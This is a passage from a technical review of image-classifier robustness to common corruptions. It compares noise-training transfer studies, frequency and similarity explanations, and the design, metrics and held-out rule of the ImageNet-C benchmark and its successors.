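Two years later, Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020) reported a much more encouraging result in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*. Their team was also in Tübingen and shared one member, Matthias Bethge, with the 2018 study. They fine-tuned a pre-trained 50-layer ResNet on photographs, adding Gaussian noise to half the images in each batch. They tried different noise strengths and trained until accuracy stopped improving, which took 30 to 90 passes through the training data. A σ of about 0.5 on the 0–1 scale, or 128 grey levels, worked best.

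The researchers tested the network on ImageNet-C. Three of its 15 corruption types are noise, so they also calculated accuracy on the other 12. They compared training with Gaussian noise to AugMix and to their own method, in which a small second network learns to generate the noise that causes the most classification errors while the classifier trains to withstand it.

| Training of the ResNet | Clean images | All 15 corruptions | 12 corruptions without noise |
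|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.1% | 39.2% | 42.3% |
| Gaussian noise, σ = 0.5 | 75.9% | 49.4% | 47.1% |
| Gaussian noise, σ from 0.08 to 0.38 | 76.1% | 49.2% | 45.2% |
| Learned noise | 76.0% | 51.1% | 47.7% |
| AugMix | 77.5% | 48.3% | 50.4% |

Training on Gaussian noise transferred very well to other noise, raising accuracy on impulse (salt-and-pepper) noise from 24% to 57%. Outside the noise types, the average gain was useful but much smaller, at 4.8 points. Accuracy rose by 11 points on glass blur, 10 on pixelation (enlarging a low-resolution copy) and 9 on JPEG compression. It did not change on brightness or contrast, and it fell by 2 points on fog.

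The values from 0.08 to 0.38 in the third row are the five strengths of Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C. Training on exactly those strengths gave better accuracy on Gaussian noise than training with σ = 0.5 (67% against 58%), but less transfer to the 12 other types.

### Why the two experiments disagree

Rusak and colleagues point out that the 2018 study used far stronger noise. This is true of its highest noise levels, but less so of the average. The eight training widths, converted in the same way as the test width and ignoring clipping, correspond to σ values from 0 to 1.73, with a mean of about 0.54. That mean is close to the strength that Rusak and colleagues found best, although a quarter of the 2018 training images had noise with σ above 1.1. The strength of the training noise therefore looks like a weak explanation on its own.

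Including clean images in training kept Rusak and colleagues' network accurate on ordinary photographs, whereas the 2018 networks trained only on noise failed on such photographs. This explains some of the contrast, but the 2018 networks that did train on clean images still scored at chance on salt-and-pepper noise.

Starting weights probably matter too. Rusak and colleagues also trained from random weights with Gaussian noise, for 120 passes, and got worse results than with fine-tuning. They compare their method with a 2019 experiment by Nic Ford and colleagues, who trained Inception v3, a later version of GoogLeNet, with noise from random weights and raised its accuracy on ImageNet-C from 38.8% to 42.7%. That gain was smaller than the one from fine-tuning the same design with σ = 0.4, which raised accuracy from 41.6% to 49.5%. But Ford's team also varied the noise strength and didn't keep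 half of each batch clean, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the starting weights.

The most important difference seems to be the severity of the test. ImageNet-C's strongest Gaussian noise has a σ of 0.38 at full contrast, and its scores also average over four milder levels. The noise in the 2018 test was equivalent to a σ of about 0.67. A standard ResNet-50 still classified 24% to 29% of ImageNet-C's noisy images correctly among 1,000 classes, whereas the 2018 network trained on clean colour photographs did no better than chance among 16. If accuracy starts at chance, moderate transfer may not produce a measurable improvement. Testing Rusak and colleagues' network on the 2018 noise images would show how much of the disagreement comes from severity.

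Both groups' results can then be correct. Training on one type of noise can help with another type at moderate strength, but the benefit may disappear when that second noise is very strong. Chen and colleagues' 2017 results for mild noise and blur fit this pattern.

### Fine and coarse detail

Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, proposed an explanation based on spatial frequency for why Gaussian noise training helps with glass blur but not with fog. Severity does not explain this difference. Any image is a sum of wave patterns. Low frequencies are broad, smooth changes in brightness, such as a bright sky above dark ground, and high frequencies are fine detail, such as fur. Photographs have most of their energy in the low frequencies.

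To classify a degradation, the researchers subtract the clean image X from the degraded image C(X) and measure how much of the difference is fine detail:

share = ‖H(C(X) − X)‖² / ‖C(X) − X‖².

Here H is a filter that keeps only high frequencies, and ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared pixel values. Gaussian noise is spread evenly over all frequencies, so its high-frequency share is much larger than a photograph's. Blur mostly changes fine detail, while fog and contrast loss mostly change coarse structure.

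On this account, a network trained on noise relies less on fine detail and more on coarse structure. This improves its accuracy on degradations that damage fine detail but reduces it on those that damage coarse structure. Yin and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet with Gaussian noise and tested them on the corruptions of ImageNet-C and its small-image version, CIFAR-10-C. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, alongside the results of Rusak and colleagues.

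| Test corruption | Yin, CIFAR-10 | Yin, ImageNet | Rusak, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impulse noise | +29 | +26 | +33 |
| Glass blur | +24 | +10 | +11 |
| Pixelation | +17 | +3 | +10 |
| JPEG compression | +11 | +4 | +9 |
| Defocus blur | −1 | +3 | +8 |
| Fog | −18 | −10 | −2 |
| Contrast loss | −25 | −9 | 0 |

The order is similar in all three columns, which is good evidence for the account. The losses on fog and contrast are much smaller in the last column. One likely reason is that Rusak and colleagues left half the images clean, while Yin and colleagues added some noise to every image. A network that also trains on clean photographs is less likely to stop using fine detail.

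Yin and colleagues tested the explanation more directly by adding noise of fixed total strength, restricted to certain frequencies. When the noise contained only the coarsest patterns, a standard CIFAR-10 network made fewer than half as many errors as the noise-trained one. With fine-grained noise, the noise-trained network was far more accurate. Putting a filter in front of a standard network to remove fine detail had effects similar to noise training: it improved accuracy on noise and many blurs but reduced it on fog and contrast loss.

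Training against adversarial examples has a similar effect. In tests by Rusak and colleagues, a 152-layer ResNet trained this way was 4.6% accurate on fog and 9.3% accurate on contrast loss, compared with 49.1% and 42.8% for a standard one. Its accuracy on Gaussian noise was nearly the same as the standard network's. The adversarially trained network also had an extra layer for removing noise, so the training may not be the only cause of the difference.

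Yin and colleagues also showed that frequency does not always predict transfer. They made a random noise with the same average mix of frequencies as CIFAR-10-C's fog and trained a CIFAR-10 network on it. The network's accuracy fell from 96.1% to 90.9% on the mildest fog and from 74.3% to 46.3% on the thickest, though it should have risen if frequency were all that mattered. They suggest that networks can learn to ignore fine detail more easily than coarse structure, because photographs contain much less fine detail. The frequency mix also leaves out how the wave patterns line up, which is what distinguishes a smooth veil of fog from random blotches.

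Another exception to the frequency account in the 2018 results is that training on uniform noise did not help with salt-and-pepper noise, or vice versa, even though both change each pixel independently and so are spread evenly over the frequencies. The account does fit the finding that training on either blur or high-pass filtering lowered accuracy on the other.

Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023), in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, measured how strongly a network's output responds to each frequency and found that this sensitivity depends on the dataset, the training method and the network's design. A degradation that affects particular frequencies may therefore reduce one network's accuracy more than another's.

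Reporting only averages can hide the trade-off. *Suppress and Diversify*, a paper from August 2026, calls data augmentation (training on altered copies of images) a dominant approach that consistently improves robustness, and it cites Yin and colleagues as part of its evidence. Their noise training raised average accuracy on CIFAR-10-C from 77% to 83%, but it greatly reduced accuracy on fog and contrast.

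### Similarity between training and test images

Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, proposed more generally that training on one change helps with another to the extent that the two look alike to a network. In a small experiment with CIFAR-10, they trained networks on images made by overlaying several altered copies of a photograph. Several shifted copies overlaid look much like a blur. Training with shifted or otherwise moved copies improved accuracy on motion blur, even though none of the training images had it, while training with colour changes did not.

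To measure similarity, they ran clean and altered photographs through a standard network and compared the responses in its last hidden layer, just before the class scores. For an image change t, they define

f(t) = average over photographs x of [g(t(x)) − g(x)],

where g(x) is the list of responses to x. Two changes are similar if they push the responses in the same direction by the same amount. The distance between a training method and a test corruption is then

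d = min over a of ‖f(a) − average f(c)‖,

where a runs over 100,000 random samples of the training changes and the average covers 100 samples c of the corruption. The authors call this the minimal sample distance.

They use the closest sample because a network needs only a few relevant examples. When they trained a network on a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur, its error on impulse noise stayed low until the share of noisy images was almost zero. A distance between the averages would have grown steadily as that share fell, predicting a steady loss of accuracy.

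Mintun and colleagues then trained networks on all 512 combinations of nine simple edits. On 12 of the 15 corruptions in CIFAR-10-C, error tended to be lower when the distance was smaller, with a rank correlation above 0.6. Less obviously, solarising (inverting the bright parts of a picture) brought the training images closer to impulse noise, because both create scattered bright pixels. The measure did poorly on brightness, possibly because brightness already varies a lot between ordinary photographs.

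The gains should shrink on corruptions unlike those in ImageNet-C if similarity drives them. To make a new set, ImageNet-C-bar, the researchers built 30 new corruptions and kept the ten farthest from ImageNet-C by a related measure. They set the severities so that both sets were about equally hard for a standard network. The table gives the error of a 50-layer ResNet. AutoAugment is a mixture of image edits that an automatic search chose for accuracy on clean images, and Patch Gaussian adds noise to one square of each image.

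| Training | Error, ImageNet-C | Error, dissimilar set |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 58.1% | 57.7% |
| AutoAugment | 55.0% | 55.7% |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3% | 56.6% |
| Learned noise (Rusak and colleagues) | 48.8% | 53.9% |
| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% |
| DeepAugment | 46.6% | 51.0% |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 41.0% | 48.3% |

Every method gained less on the dissimilar set. Patch Gaussian's advantage fell from 8.8 points to 1.1. Five networks whose robustness came mainly from other sources, such as more training data or a newer design, did not show this pattern, so the new set's difficulty alone does not explain the smaller gains.

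The results for learned noise show how far noise training transfers beyond ImageNet-C. On one new corruption, a fine-grained noise that resembles impulse noise, training with learned noise gave an error of 35.8%, against 68.6% for standard training. On the other nine, the average error was 55.9%, against 56.5%, because gains on fine wave patterns were nearly cancelled out by losses on checkerboards and on two kinds of coarse, cloudy noise, much as the frequency account would predict. So on corruptions chosen to be unfamiliar, noise training helped mainly with noise, and the 2018 conclusion looks closer to the truth than the ImageNet-C scores suggest.

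The fine-grained noise also shows a weakness in the similarity measure, which can rate two changes as different even when training on one helps with the other. The measure placed this noise far from everything in ImageNet-C. Mintun and colleagues suggest that the network may have responded differently to it because its specks are dark, whereas impulse noise includes bright ones.

The two noises of 2018 seemed alike to people but were not alike for the networks, perhaps because similarity for a network need not match similarity for a person. Nobody in these studies measured the distance between the two noises, so this is a guess. In an appendix, Yin and colleagues reported an experiment with milder corruptions. They trained a network on all but one of the CIFAR-10-C corruptions they could apply and tested it on the one left out, repeating this for 13 corruptions. Accuracy was at least 85%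 on every corruption left out. On impulse noise it was 90.2%, compared with 54.3% for a standard network. The two 2018 networks trained in the same way had scored 11.0% and 13.6%.

Much of this success is probably due to similar degradations in the training images. The training images for the impulse noise test included two other kinds of noise, and those for defocus blur included Gaussian blur. Rusak and colleagues saw a similar effect when they let their learned noise form small clumps instead of changing each pixel independently. Accuracy on snow rose from 36% to 39%, and they point out that the clumps look like snowflakes.

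Training on many kinds of image changes makes it more likely that at least one resembles the degradation a camera produces. In Mintun and colleagues' tests, adding a few relevant changes helped far more than adding many irrelevant ones hurt. Yin and colleagues removed AutoAugment's changes to brightness and contrast, and it still raised average accuracy on CIFAR-10-C from 77% to 86%, with gains on all but one corruption.

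Leaving the test degradations out of training is common, but Mintun and colleagues argue that it is not enough. A training method can exclude motion blur and still use overlaid copies of an image that look like motion blur. They recommend developing a method on one set of degradations and running the final test on a dissimilar set.

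## ImageNet-C: what it kept from the earlier studies, what it added and what it ruled out

Before ImageNet-C, each group chose its own images, networks, severities and score. The table lists seven studies that came out before the first version of ImageNet-C in July 2018.

| Study | Images | Networks | Noise | Blur | Score | Training on degraded images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dodge and Karam, 2016 | 10,000 from ImageNet | VGG-16 and three others | Gaussian, σ = 10 to 100 | Gaussian, σ = 1 to 9 pixels | accuracy curves | no |
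| Vasiljevic and colleagues, 2016 | 50,000 from ImageNet | mainly VGG-16 | none | disks of radius 2 to 8 pixels, motion, Gaussian | mainly top-5 accuracy | yes |
| Zhou and colleagues, 2017 | MNIST, CIFAR-10, ImageNet | LeNet-5, a small network, AlexNet | Gaussian, σ up to 4 | disks of radius up to 4 pixels, motion | error | yes |
| Dodge and Karam, 2017 | two Caltech sets, Scene67, 50 ImageNet classes | VGG-16 | Gaussian, σ up to 100 | Gaussian, up to 10 pixels | AUC | yes |
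| Geirhos and colleagues, 2017 | 16 categories from ImageNet | AlexNet, GoogLeNet, VGG-16 | uniform, width 0.03 to 0.9, at 30% contrast | none | top-1 accuracy | preliminary tests only |
| Temel and colleagues, 2017 | 14 kinds of traffic sign | seven basic classifiers | film-effect setting, 20 to 71 | film-effect settings | accuracy | yes |
| Hosseini and colleagues, 2017 | 100 from ImageNet | Google's service | impulse, 5% to 35% | none | noise needed to change the label | not possible |

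VGG-16 appears in four of the seven rows, but its results can't be combined because the studies used different severities, scores and numbers of classes. Anyone with a new network had to rerun one of these experiments to find out whether it did better.

### Fifteen corruption types

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2018), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations*, proposed a fixed test that would prevent "moving goal posts and result cherry picking". They posted this version on 4 July 2018 and the final one in March 2019. They applied 15 types of corruption, at five severities each, to ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, producing 75 degraded copies of every image. Four extra types, one for each group of corruptions, are for tuning a method before the test.

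| Group | Types that count towards the score | Extra type |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian noise, shot noise, impulse noise | speckle noise (stronger on bright pixels) |
| Blur | defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom | Gaussian blur |
| Weather | snow, frost, fog, brightness | spatter (rain or mud on the lens) |
| Digital | contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation, JPEG | saturation |

ImageNet-C kept noise, blur, contrast loss and JPEG compression, all of which were in Dodge and Karam's 2016 study. It added snow and fog, which the earlier ImageNet studies had not tested, though CURE-TSR had included rain, snow and haze. Gaussian blur, the most common choice in the earlier work, is an extra type in ImageNet-C that doesn't count towards the score.

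Where possible, the software varies a corruption from image to image, for example by drawing a new cloud pattern for each foggy image and a random direction for each motion blur. Hendrycks and Dietterich then saved the results as lightly compressed JPEG files, so an image with Gaussian noise also has slight compression damage.

The project's notes, reproduced in ecosyste.ms' *Corruption and Perturbation Robustness (ICLR 2019)*, strongly recommend testing on these JPEG files instead of corrupting images afresh, so that different laboratories test on exactly the same noise. But JPEG files can lower accuracy on low-contrast images, which is why Geirhos and colleagues recommended a lossless format in 2017. ImageNet-C's strongest contrast setting keeps only 5% of the original contrast, so the file format may account for some of the errors there. Hendrycks and Dietterich don't report a comparison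 with lossless files.

Hendrycks and Dietterich warned in 2018 that tests on 32-pixel images did not predict robustness on larger ones. The final version of the benchmark nevertheless included a small-image edition, CIFAR-10-C, and much of the later research on transfer relied on it.

### Corruption Error

Let E(s, c) be a network's top-1 error on corruption type c at severity s. Its Corruption Error (CE) on that type is

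CE(c) = Σ E(s, c) / Σ E_AlexNet(s, c),

where both sums run over the five severities. The mean Corruption Error (mCE) is the average of the 15 CE values. Both are usually percentages, and AlexNet scores 100% by definition.

On JPEG compression, AlexNet's error averages 60.7% over the five severities. The 50-layer ResNet has a CE of 77%, so its error averages 0.77 × 60.7%, or about 47%. The last column of the table repeats this calculation for other corruption types.

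| Corruption | AlexNet's mean error | ResNet-50's CE | ResNet-50's mean error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impulse noise | 92.3% | 83% | 77% |
| Gaussian noise | 88.6% | 80% | 71% |
| Contrast | 85.3% | 71% | 61% |
| Glass blur | 82.6% | 89% | 74% |
| Defocus blur | 82.0% | 75% | 62% |
| JPEG compression | 60.7% | 77% | 47% |
| Brightness | 56.5% | 57% | 32% |

Hendrycks and Dietterich divide a network's error on each corruption by AlexNet's because some corruptions are harder than others. Fog, for instance, hides objects more than a change of brightness does. The resulting CE measures how a network compares with AlexNet, so it is a poor guide to which corruption does the most harm. ResNet-50 has the same CE on JPEG compression and pixelation, 77%, although its error is about 47% on the first and 55% on the second.

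Contrast loss shows how much the choice of scale matters. AlexNet's error on contrast is 85.3%, its fifth highest among the 15 types and higher than its error on any of the four kinds of blur. Yet Dodge and Karam had found that networks tolerate contrast loss fairly well and blur badly. By ResNet-50's CE, contrast is the third easiest type.

A second score, the Relative CE, subtracts each network's clean error before comparing the network with AlexNet. JPEG compression adds 17.2 points to AlexNet's clean error of 43.5% and about 23 points to ResNet-50's clean error of 23.9%. ResNet-50's Relative CE is therefore 132% for JPEG compression, and it averages 105% over all 15 corruption types. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that networks had become more accurate on corrupted images mainly because they had become more accurate in general, and that robustness itself had "barely changed" from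 AlexNet to ResNet.

This conclusion also depends on the scale, because a more accurate network can lose more points. If a corruption made every answer wrong, ResNet-50 would lose 76.1 points of accuracy and AlexNet 56.5. ResNet-50's Relative CE would then be 135%, even though the two networks had failed equally.

Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks*, measure robustness by dividing accuracy on corrupted images by accuracy on clean ones. Based on Hendrycks and Dietterich's published errors, AlexNet keeps about 37% of its clean accuracy over the 15 corruption types and ResNet-50 about 51%. By this measure, robustness improved considerably from AlexNet to ResNet-50, but not against JPEG compression, where both keep about 70%.

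### Severities compared with those of 2016

The ImageNet-C code is public, and the machine-learning package yamle includes an adapted copy with the settings for full-size images. The table compares these settings with those of Dodge and Karam.

| Degradation | 2016 range | 2016 average | ImageNet-C settings | ImageNet-C average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise (σ, 0–255 scale) | 10 to 100 | 55 | 20, 31, 46, 66, 97 | 52 |
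| Gaussian blur (σ in pixels) | 1 to 9 | 5 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 (extra type) | 3.2 |
| JPEG quality | 20 to 2 | 11 | 25, 18, 15, 10, 7 | 15 |
| Contrast kept | 100% to 0% | 50% | 40%, 30%, 20%, 10%, 5% | 21% |

The ranges overlap for all four degradations and nearly coincide for noise. Hendrycks and Dietterich may still have chosen theirs independently, because two groups looking for the point where networks begin to fail could easily arrive at similar values. Neither version of their paper cites the earlier study or explains how they chose the settings, beyond saying that the corruptions range from negligible to "pulverizing".

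Differences in severity explain much of the disagreement about contrast. Six of the eleven contrast settings from 2016 are milder than the mildest one in ImageNet-C, so a network can do well on all six and still have a high average error on ImageNet-C. For JPEG compression, ImageNet-C is the milder test. Dodge and Karam saw accuracy fall at quality levels below 10, and only one of ImageNet-C's five settings is that low.

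ImageNet-C's defocus disks have radii of 3, 4, 6, 8 and 10 pixels in an image 224 pixels wide. Vasiljevic and colleagues' largest disk had shrunk to 5.3 pixels when it reached the network at their best scale, so ImageNet-C's disks are larger from the third severity on. ImageNet-C's impulse noise replaces between 3% and 27% of the colour values. In an earlier study, Google's service changed its label at 14.25% impulse noise on average, between ImageNet-C's third and fourth severities.

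Shot noise, which imitates a sensor counting individual photons, has no counterpart in the earlier studies. A pure white pixel corresponds to an average count of 60 in each colour at the mildest setting and 3 at the strongest. Because such small counts vary a lot by chance, a mid-grey pixel has a standard deviation of about 23 grey levels at the mildest setting and about 104 at the strongest, before clipping.

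### The rule against training on the test corruptions

In the 2018 version, Hendrycks and Dietterich say that a network should not train on any of the 75 corruptions. They repeat this in the final version's description of the dataset, but in its protocol they only discourage the practice and ask researchers to state clearly whether they trained on the corruptions. They allow cropping, mirroring, other distortions such as uniform noise, and any additional training set.

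This held-out rule has the strongest link to the earlier studies, because the 2019 protocol refers readers to the related work section for the rule's justification. That section cites Geirhos and colleagues and Vasiljevic and colleagues for the finding that training on one degradation does not carry over to others. Both versions also give a reason that does not depend on earlier studies, which is that researchers who train on the test corruptions will overestimate how well their network copes with new ones. Hendrycks and Dietterich also argued in 2018 that people easily handle new distortions, such as new Instagram filters, and that a test should require networks to do the same, so they might well have adopted the rule without the fine-tuning results.

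The other design choices have weaker links to the earlier studies. Hendrycks and Dietterich say they used many corruption types so that a better score would reflect a general gain in robustness, and they support this with their own experiment on stability training. They explain the five severity levels only by saying that corruptions vary in strength. CURE-TSR had already used five levels, but the first version of the ImageNet-C paper does not cite it, and the final version does not credit it for the design.

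Speech recognition is a more likely model, and both versions discuss it at some length. Researchers in the field had shared collections of noisy test recordings since 2000. Hendrycks and Dietterich also borrowed a method from that field, equalising brightness values, which is described below.

The rule excludes the main experiment of the earlier studies, which was to train a network on a degradation and measure how much accuracy it recovered. An ImageNet-C score therefore cannot show whether a network fails because the corruption destroyed information or because the network was not trained on it. For example, ResNet-50 misclassifies about 74% of the glass-blur images, but the benchmark does not show how many of them a network trained on glass blur could classify correctly.

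### How accurately the paper describes its predecessors

Hendrycks and Dietterich write that fine-tuning on one type of blur is not enough to generalise to others, but it would have been more accurate to say that it generalises partially. Vasiljevic and colleagues found that training on defocus blur lowered accuracy on straight-line motion blur, but they also reported a fair amount of generalisation between degrees and types of blur. As Laugros and colleagues note, training on camera shake helped with defocus blur, and vice versa.

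The paper also says that fine-tuning on several blurs can slightly reduce performance. This is correct if it refers to clean images, but the paper does not mention the far larger gain on blurred ones.

The ImageNet-C paper cites a 2017 paper by Geirhos and colleagues for the finding that fine-tuning on specific corruptions does not generalise. The result comes from one paragraph on preliminary experiments in the 2017 paper's appendix, where Geirhos and colleagues report that fine-tuning on uniform noise did not improve accuracy on salt-and-pepper noise. They give no numbers and say that a full account is in preparation. The main text of the paper tests only pre-trained networks. The 2018 study with the transfer matrix appeared after the first version of ImageNet-C, so it can't be the source.

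The citation is therefore genuine, but Hendrycks and Dietterich's summary makes the evidence published at the time sound firmer than it was. The appendix says that fine-tuning "does not seem to generalize well". The later transfer matrix confirmed this for very strong noise, but Rusak and colleagues found good transfer between the milder noises in ImageNet-C itself.

They describe Dodge and Karam's mixture of experts as assuming that the corruptions are known beforehand. This is true of training, which needs one expert per degradation, but the corruption in a test image need not be known, because a gating network determines how to weight the experts. In the 2018 version, they also correctly point out that Dodge and Karam did not test combinations of degradations, but neither does ImageNet-C.

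The most surprising omission from the citations is Dodge and Karam's 2016 study, the closest forerunner on ImageNet. Both versions of the paper cite the pair's 2017 papers but not this one. Hendrycks and Dietterich first described their datasets as the first benchmarks for corruption robustness and surface variation, as far as they knew. In 2019 they added citations to the CURE datasets and described their own as the first "comprehensive" benchmarks. This narrower claim is easier to defend, because no earlier test combined 1,000 classes, this many types of degradation and a common score.

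### Stability training and denoising

A shared test also let Hendrycks and Dietterich re-examine remedies that had looked promising elsewhere. One was stability training, which Stephan Zheng and colleagues proposed in 2016 after finding that ordinary training on noisy images could make a network fit its data poorly. Their method trains the network to classify the clean image x and to give similar outputs for a noisy copy x′. The quantity to minimise is

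−ln p(correct class, x) − α Σ pₖ(x) ln pₖ(x′),

where pₖ is the probability that the network assigns to class k and α sets the weight of the second part. Suppose there are two classes, and the network gives them 0.9 and 0.1 on the clean image but 0.5 each on the noisy copy. The sum in the second part, with its minus sign, is then 0.69. It would fall to its minimum of 0.33 if the network also gave 0.9 and 0.1 on the noisy copy.

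Hendrycks and Dietterich fine-tuned a ResNet-50 in this way for five passes through the data. They tried three strengths of uniform noise and three values of α, and all nine combinations gave a higher mCE than the original network. Stability training did not help even with the noise corruptions. Zheng and colleagues had tested it on images with subtle differences. Hendrycks and Dietterich took the failure as proof that such methods need a diverse test set.

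However, the noise they trained with was very weak. The strongest they tried, uniform noise of width 0.1, has a standard deviation of about 15 grey levels, compared with 20 for the mildest Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C. Rusak and colleagues later got large gains by fine-tuning the same design on Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 128. They used plain noisy training, so their result doesn't show that stability training works, but it does make a failure with weak noise less informative.

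Denoising did more harm, raising ResNet-50's mCE from 76.7% to 82.1%. Hendrycks and Dietterich cleaned each image with non-local means, which replaces a pixel with an average of other pixels whose surroundings look similar. They used an automatic estimate of the noise to set the strength of the cleaning. They think the method also smoothed away fine detail in images without noise, and that this outweighed its benefit on noisy ones.

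Hosseini and colleagues had restored most of Google's labels by filtering out noise, but they filtered only pictures to which they had added noise. Their result may therefore not apply to the 12 of ImageNet-C's 15 corruption types that are not noise, or to a camera system that does not know whether a picture is noisy.

Hendrycks and Dietterich had slightly more success when they evened out the brightness values within small regions of each image and fine-tuned ResNet-50 on the results, which lowered its mCE to 74.5%. The comparison with denoising is uneven because they mention no fine-tuning on denoised images. A network trained on such slightly smoothed images might have classified them more accurately, as VGG-16 did with blurred ones.

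Changing the network helped more than any of this. ResNeXt-50, a variant of ResNet with many parallel branches, had an mCE of 68.2%, though its clean error was only one point lower than ResNet-50's.

### Corruptions that count more than once

An average over 15 corruption types gives each one equal weight, but some of them are closely related. Laugros and colleagues measured how closely two corruptions are related with an overlapping score. They trained one network on each corruption and a standard one on clean images, and defined R as a network's accuracy on a corruption divided by its clean accuracy. For each corruption, they divided the gain in R over the standard network from training on the other corruption by the gain from training on the corruption itself. The score is the average of the two ratios, or zero if that average is negative.

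In an invented example, a standard network keeps 40% of its accuracy on either of two corruptions, and a specialist keeps 90% on the one it was trained on. Training on the first corruption raises retained accuracy on the second to 65%, and training on the second raises it on the first to 50%. The ratios are 25/50 and 10/50, and their mean gives an overlap of 0.35. Because the score combines two cells of a transfer matrix into one number, it doesn't show any asymmetry between them.

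Laugros and colleagues computed the score for every pair of ImageNet-C corruptions, using 100 ImageNet classes and two network designs, which gave very similar results. The three noises overlapped strongly. Noise, blur, pixelation and JPEG compression, all of which damage texture, also overlapped significantly. The overlap between the noises fits the results of Rusak and colleagues better than those of the 2018 transfer matrix.

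The researchers then split the benchmark's 15 corruption types into two sets. The first contains the eight with the most overlap (the noises, the blurs and pixelation), and the second contains the other seven. They also built two corruptions that don't overlap with any of the 15. One paints a plain border over the edges of the image, and the other covers a random square. The table gives the CE of five ResNet-50s.

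| Training | Eight overlapping types | Other seven types | Border | Covered square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 81 | 73 | 53 | 63 |
| Images in the style of paintings, plus ordinary ones | 71 | 68 | 56 | 69 |
| AugMix | 66 | 65 | 50 | 63 |
| Learned noise (Rusak and colleagues) | 60 | 68 | 58 | 71 |
| DeepAugment | 59 | 63 | 60 | 72 |

All four methods improved more on the first set than on the second. Laugros and colleagues call this a direct consequence of ImageNet-C's lack of balance, since the methods' designers used that benchmark to judge them. That may be part of the reason, but learned noise would help mainly with noise whatever test its designers had used.

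Three of the four methods made the network worse on the border and the covered square. Both hide part of the picture, so they are not degradations in the sense used here, and a benchmark of image quality could reasonably leave them out. The results still show that a better mCE does not imply general robustness.

Overlap also weakens the held-out rule. In the 2018 version, researchers may train on the four extra types, which include speckle noise and Gaussian blur. Laugros and colleagues did not report scores for these, but speckle noise probably overlaps with the three test noises, and Gaussian blur with defocus blur.

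### People, mixtures and curves

Hendrycks and Dietterich call the networks "decidedly subhuman" based on their Relative mCE, but they did not test any people on the ImageNet-C images. Given the tests in Tübingen and Arizona, the claim was probably right about how networks of that time handled noise and blur, but they had no measurements to support it for frost or elastic distortion.

Without human scores, it is also hard to say whether the strongest setting is fair. *SwordBench* (2026), which uses ImageNet-C to test methods for steering image representations, leaves out severity 5 because it often hides the object and makes classification impractical. This seems too pessimistic for Gaussian noise, since severity 5 has a σ of 97 and people still recognised dog breeds well at 100, but snow or fog might be different.

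Some newer tests use distortion levels that people have checked. *DistortBench* (2026), which tests whether multimodal models can identify distortions, takes 25 of its 27 distortion types from KADID-10k, an image-quality collection. KADID-10k's makers set five levels by hand so that visible quality would fall in roughly equal steps, and confirmed them with 30 ratings per image. The five JPEG quality settings are 43, 36, 24, 7 and 4. ImageNet-C's five settings, from 25 to 7, cover little more than the step from the third level to the fourth. However, KADID-10k's raters judged how good a picture looked, and the subject of a terrible-looking picture can still be obvious.

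A higher severity level does not guarantee greater damage. *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (2026) measures the strength of each level on COCO photographs for a range of degradations, including a family in the style of ImageNet-C. For an obstructed lens, which is outside that family, two of the three measures peak at level 4 and fall slightly at level 5.

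ImageNet-C applies one corruption at a time, apart from the light JPEG compression. Zhou and colleagues had already combined blur, motion and noise in one image, and Hendrycks and Dietterich remark that people cope with new combinations. A network's mCE does not show whether the errors caused by each corruption add up or multiply when a photograph is dark, blurred and compressed at once.

The single score also replaces the accuracy curves of 2016. Suppose one network has an error of 40% at every severity, and another has errors of 20%, 20%, 20%, 50% and 90%. Both sets of errors add up to 200, so the networks have the same CE. The second network is better for a camera that rarely takes very bad pictures, but the first is safer where such pictures are common. Anyone can plot the curves from the released images, but the paper's main table gives only one number per corruption type.

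### The held-out rule after web-scale training

In 2018, researchers could follow the held-out rule by leaving 15 known operations out of their training software. Some corruption still got into the training data, because ImageNet's photographs are JPEG files and some are blurred. But most were of good quality, so heavy corruption was new to the networks.

The project's leaderboard closely follows those conditions. It lists only ResNet-50s trained on the 1,000-class ImageNet, and its best entry, DeepAugment with AugMix, has an mCE of 53.6%. The copy on ecosyste.ms shows no change to the project after August 2022.

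The written protocol is looser, since it permits any additional training set. Later models were trained on hundreds of millions of web images, including blurred and compressed ones. *LAION-C* (2025), a benchmark named after one such collection, argues that most of ImageNet-C's corruptions are therefore no longer new to these models. Their ImageNet-C scores are approaching the maximum, but it is unclear whether this is because they have learned to generalise or because they trained on similar images.

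*LAION-C* replaces the 15 types with six that web pictures are unlikely to contain, such as a mosaic built from many small images. These distortions are hard for current models, including multimodal ones, but the best models matched or beat the best human participants in laboratory tests on the same images. This supports the Tübingen group's 2021 finding that the largest models had caught up with people on most of the older distortions.

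The new corruption types in *LAION-C* are less useful for judging a camera system, because cameras rarely produce effects such as mosaics. Hendrycks and Dietterich wanted corruptions that were both common in practice and absent from training. When the training data come from the whole web, a common corruption is almost certain to be in them, so *LAION-C* uses novel corruptions that are less realistic. Someone who needs a network to work on blurred photographs would instead test it on realistic blur, even if the network had been trained on blurred photographs.

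The corruptions are probably not all equally common in web training data. *SwordBench* tested CLIP, one of these web-trained models, and found that Gaussian noise clearly lowered its accuracy from severity 3 and shot noise from severity 4. Compressed and slightly blurred pictures are common on the web, while pictures with noise that strong are presumably rare. The mCE of a model like CLIP therefore averages over both corruption types that were common in its training data and types that were rare.
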